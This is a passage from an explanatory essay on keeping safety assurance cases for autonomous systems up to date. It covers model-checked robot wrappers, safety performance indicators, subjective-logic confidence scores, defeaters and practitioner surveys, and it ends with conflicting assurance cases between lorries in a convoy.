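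They modelled the wrapper as a state machine and used a model checker to prove that it is deterministic and cannot deadlock. The model has 209 states, with 415 transitions without timing and 624 with it. They wrote further requirements in the same form, including one that every radiation reading must lead to the right speed command. A second model, written for the program PRISM, adds probabilities. Each move has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and each successful move has an 8% chance of reaching warning-level radiation and a 2% chance of reaching critical radiation.

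When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, a plug-in reruns PRISM and regenerates the corresponding part of the GSN argument. This part has one overall claim and a narrower claim for each property, linked to that property's formula and result. Engineers still manually add the other model checker's results and the markers that would connect claims to monitors on the robot.

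The plug-in saves a lot of copying and should prevent old results from remaining in the case. However, it cannot tell whether a formula means what its description says. One property appears in the paper as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Its formula actually states that the robot is certain, sooner or later, to be in warning-level radiation and in the slower mode. But in the published model, the robot completes its route without meeting any raised radiation in

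(0.99 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ 63%

of missions, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works. The plug-in would reproduce this mismatch in every new version of the case until somebody noticed it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have developed only the design-time phase so far. In the planned runtime phase, a monitor would reopen a claim when one of its assumptions failed or when confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. In a planned third phase, after a change to the robot, software would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then decide which evidence to replace first, based on how critical each claim is and what the new evidence would cost. They also leave to future work learned components, which are the main reason that cases need updating so often.

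### Safety performance indicators

Confidence in a claim can change during operation only if something measurable bears on it. UL 4600, the standard for vehicles without human supervision, uses safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must never hit a pedestrian. A lesser claim in its safety case might be that the car stays at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be flawed.

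An indicator of this kind is called leading because it warns of harm before anyone is hurt, while a lagging indicator, such as the number of accidents, measures harm that has already happened. Leading indicators are useful because they produce data quickly. A fleet that would need years to establish its rate of fatal accidents might record thousands of close passes in a month. But close passes are evidence about collisions only if the two have similar causes. A car could stay a metre away from every pedestrian it detects and still run over one it misses, and an indicator that relied on the same detector would record nothing unusual.

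### Updating a claim with subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Herd and Heinemann use, splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If an indicator has been satisfied r times and violated s times, then

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, which determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The expected probability is

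belief + a × uncertainty

where a, the base rate, is the probability assumed before there is any evidence. With the usual values of W = 2 and a = 0.5, this is the same formula that CUBICS used to estimate a detector's success rate:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 98 successes | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 98 successes and 3 violations | 0.951 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.961 |

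The three violations lower the expected probability from 0.99 to about 0.96. They also slightly reduce the uncertainty, because they are evidence too.

The 0.96 estimates how often the indicator is satisfied, which may be very different from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that violations occur at most once in 1,000 observations. If that were true, three or more violations would occur by chance in no more than about one in 6,500 series of 101 observations, so the claim is almost certainly false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain a similar distinction with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes the forecasting rather than the weather.

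### A penalty for violations

Herd and Heinemann consider simply counting observations too slow for safety. Their rule adds the latest observations to the earlier ones, then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator has been violated.

Suppose that after 98 successes, the next ten video frames contain three violations. Plain counting then gives an expected probability of 0.964. Based on these ten frames alone, the belief in a violation is 3/12, or 0.25. If the rule moved that share of the belief to disbelief, the expected probability would fall to about 0.73. Getting back to 0.99 would then take about 2,900 frames without a violation, compared with 290 under plain counting.

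A sharp drop like this is useful for getting attention, but the result no longer estimates how often anything happens. Engineers should therefore treat it as an alarm level and not use it to calculate failure rates. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that they put responsiveness ahead of a proper Bayesian update.

They tried the rule in a driving simulator, on a car that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the drive, a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the software updated the claim after every ten frames. Belief in the claim fell when the detector missed cones and then recovered slowly. It rose steadily on a stretch without violations, and a short drive at night removed less of the uncertainty. The rule therefore behaves as intended, but they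 give no figures for how often it would raise a false alarm or raise an alarm too late.

The evidence used by the rule also has problems. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. Under the published procedure, a frame with no cones counts as a success, so driving along a motorway with no cones could raise confidence in the car's cone detector. The rule also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they often share the same light and obstructions. Herd and Heinemann plan to work on this last problem.

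### Looking for doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or argument step in an assurance case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give the example of a small drone whose assurance case includes the claim that the battery has enough charge for the flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". Successful flights would raise a score based on counting them, but would not resolve this doubt if they were all too short to drain the battery.

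Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assurance cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) summarises the approach as three views of a case. The positive view concerns whether the argument is sound, the negative view concerns finding defeaters and trying to resolve them, and the residual view concerns the doubts that remain, which somebody must accept before the case is complete.

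Assurance 2.0 allows numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby regard confidence as a degree of belief, most naturally expressed as a probability. But this probability supplements a sound argument and a search for defeaters, and cannot replace either.

Barrett and colleagues also found out how demanding the numbers are. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a case about whether an AI model could help people to carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because

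0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%) gives almost the same answer and doesn't require the components to be independent. With 500 components, each would need about 99.99% confidence. Few experts could honestly claim that much confidence in a judgement about how people or machines will behave. Barrett and colleagues point out that the requirement could be less severe if several separate arguments supported the same claim.

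Bloomfield and Rushby want the critical claims of a case to be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no new information should be able to overturn them. This seems hard to reconcile with confidence that rises and falls during operation, so they assign indicators to the lesser claims. If a problem with a lesser claim spreads to a critical one, the case was deficient all along. On this view, when a score falls, engineers should look for the reason, which a figure such as 0.96 does not identify. If the three violations all happened in low sun, they have found a defeater, and they can keep the machine off the road in those conditions or improve the detector.

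The search for defeaters is also the main remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency of people writing a safety case to notice what supports it. Gohar and colleagues write that several aviation incidents have been linked in part to flawed assurance cases. They sorted published defeaters into seven categories that reviewers could use as a checklist. Their collection covers only six safety arguments from ten papers because few companies publish their cases. Automatic updating does little against confirmation bias and could make it worse. A maker attaches indicators to the claims it has thought of, so a hazard missing from the case has no indicator, and every update will make the case look a little stronger.

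### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, nine of them in the car industry. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. They doubted that anybody could choose the input numbers reliably, and some thought a baseless number was worse than none because managers might trust it. It was also unclear whether a result of, say, 0.82 would justify deploying the system. Work by Graydon and Holloway gives the critics some support. When the two tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several such methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results.

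Opinions of defeaters were much better. One participant's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When the company started looking for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about half of them hard to fix. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because nobody can show that the list of doubts is complete. Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, so defeaters may be less common in industry generally.

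Only six of the 19 listed having a case that evolves with the system as a reason to write one. Thirteen said extra work was a barrier to assessing confidence. A large case can have around 500 elements, so at ten minutes each, a single review would take more than 80 hours, or about half of one person's working month. A maker that releases software monthly could hardly repeat that review for every release. Tools that identify which parts of the argument have changed would therefore be valuable even if they never calculated a confidence score.

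### Whose case is it?

In a convoy of lorries from different makers, each maker has its own assurance case. The follower's case depends on the claim that the leader never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, but the evidence for that claim belongs to the leader's maker. No maker's case covers the convoy as a whole. If the operator of the joining service took responsibility for a case that did, it would need the right to see every maker's evidence.

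Suppose the follower's radar now records the leader braking at 6.4 m/s², above the claimed limit. If the reading is reliable, this single violation disproves the claim that the leader never exceeds the limit. Subjective logic would still give an expected probability of 0.98 that the leader stays within the limit, based on 98 stops within it and one violation. The safe gap at 90 km/h, with a radio link, increases from 18 to about 21 metres. The follower should drop back at once, without waiting for the leader's maker to agree.

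A sensible rule would therefore let any member whose safety depended on a claim reopen it, but the maker would have to supply new evidence, and somebody independent would have to accept it, before the lorries relied on the claim again. However, if each of ten lorries wrongly reopened a claim once every 100 hours, the convoy would have to spread out about once every ten hours. A dishonest member could also reopen claims to disrupt its competitors, so the lorries would need to sign their reports.

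### Can a machine judge its own case in time?

At 90 km/h, a lorry travels 50 metres in the two seconds that ENTRUST allowed for finding a new configuration of the underwater vehicle. That is almost three times the 18-metre gap. In an emergency, the lorry therefore has to use an answer people worked out beforehand, as it does with a conditional safety certificate. Otherwise, it could drop back first and then spend several seconds calculating whether a shorter gap was justified, just as the underwater vehicle could stop and wait for a suitable configuration.

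Another difficulty, besides speed, is that a lorry's software cannot count a violation when its detector overlooks a cone. In a federation, the lorry behind passes the same cone a moment later and can report it. Such reports would be better evidence than anything the first lorry could collect alone, provided that the two lorries do not have the same detector with the same weakness.

Even with good evidence, a machine should be able to give up permissions more freely than it acquires them. It can safely withdraw a claim or choose between arguments that people have already examined. If it wrote and approved a new argument itself, no person would have made the judgement that Rushby considered essential. People need days or weeks to make that judgement properly, but the convoy may last only forty minutes.

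### When two cases conflict

The leader's own log might record the same stop at 5.9 metres per second squared, within the limit. The case from the leader's maker then contains evidence for the claim, while the follower's case contains evidence against it, and both records have valid signatures.

Simply combining the two cases would be dangerous. In Rushby's notation, the combined assumptions would contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A theorem prover could therefore "prove" that the convoy was safe with no gap between vehicles. Software would have to check that the assumptions were consistent before trying to prove anything from them.

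Combining the opinions would hide the problem in a different way. If the leader had 98 clean records and the follower had three violations, merging them with subjective logic would give 0.96. A single reliable source reporting all 101 stops would give the same figure, so the result wouldn't show that the two lorries disagreed.

In this example, the follower can act on the more cautious figure until somebody inspects the leader's brakes. That does not work when the two cases call for opposite actions, for instance if the leader must brake hard to protect a pedestrian and the follower depends on it braking gently. The makers have to settle such conflicts before the lorries meet, including whose evidence counts and what everyone does while it is in dispute. If they cannot agree, their lorries should not form a convoy, and a lorry that ends up behind another should keep the 56 metres it needs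 when it has no guarantees.
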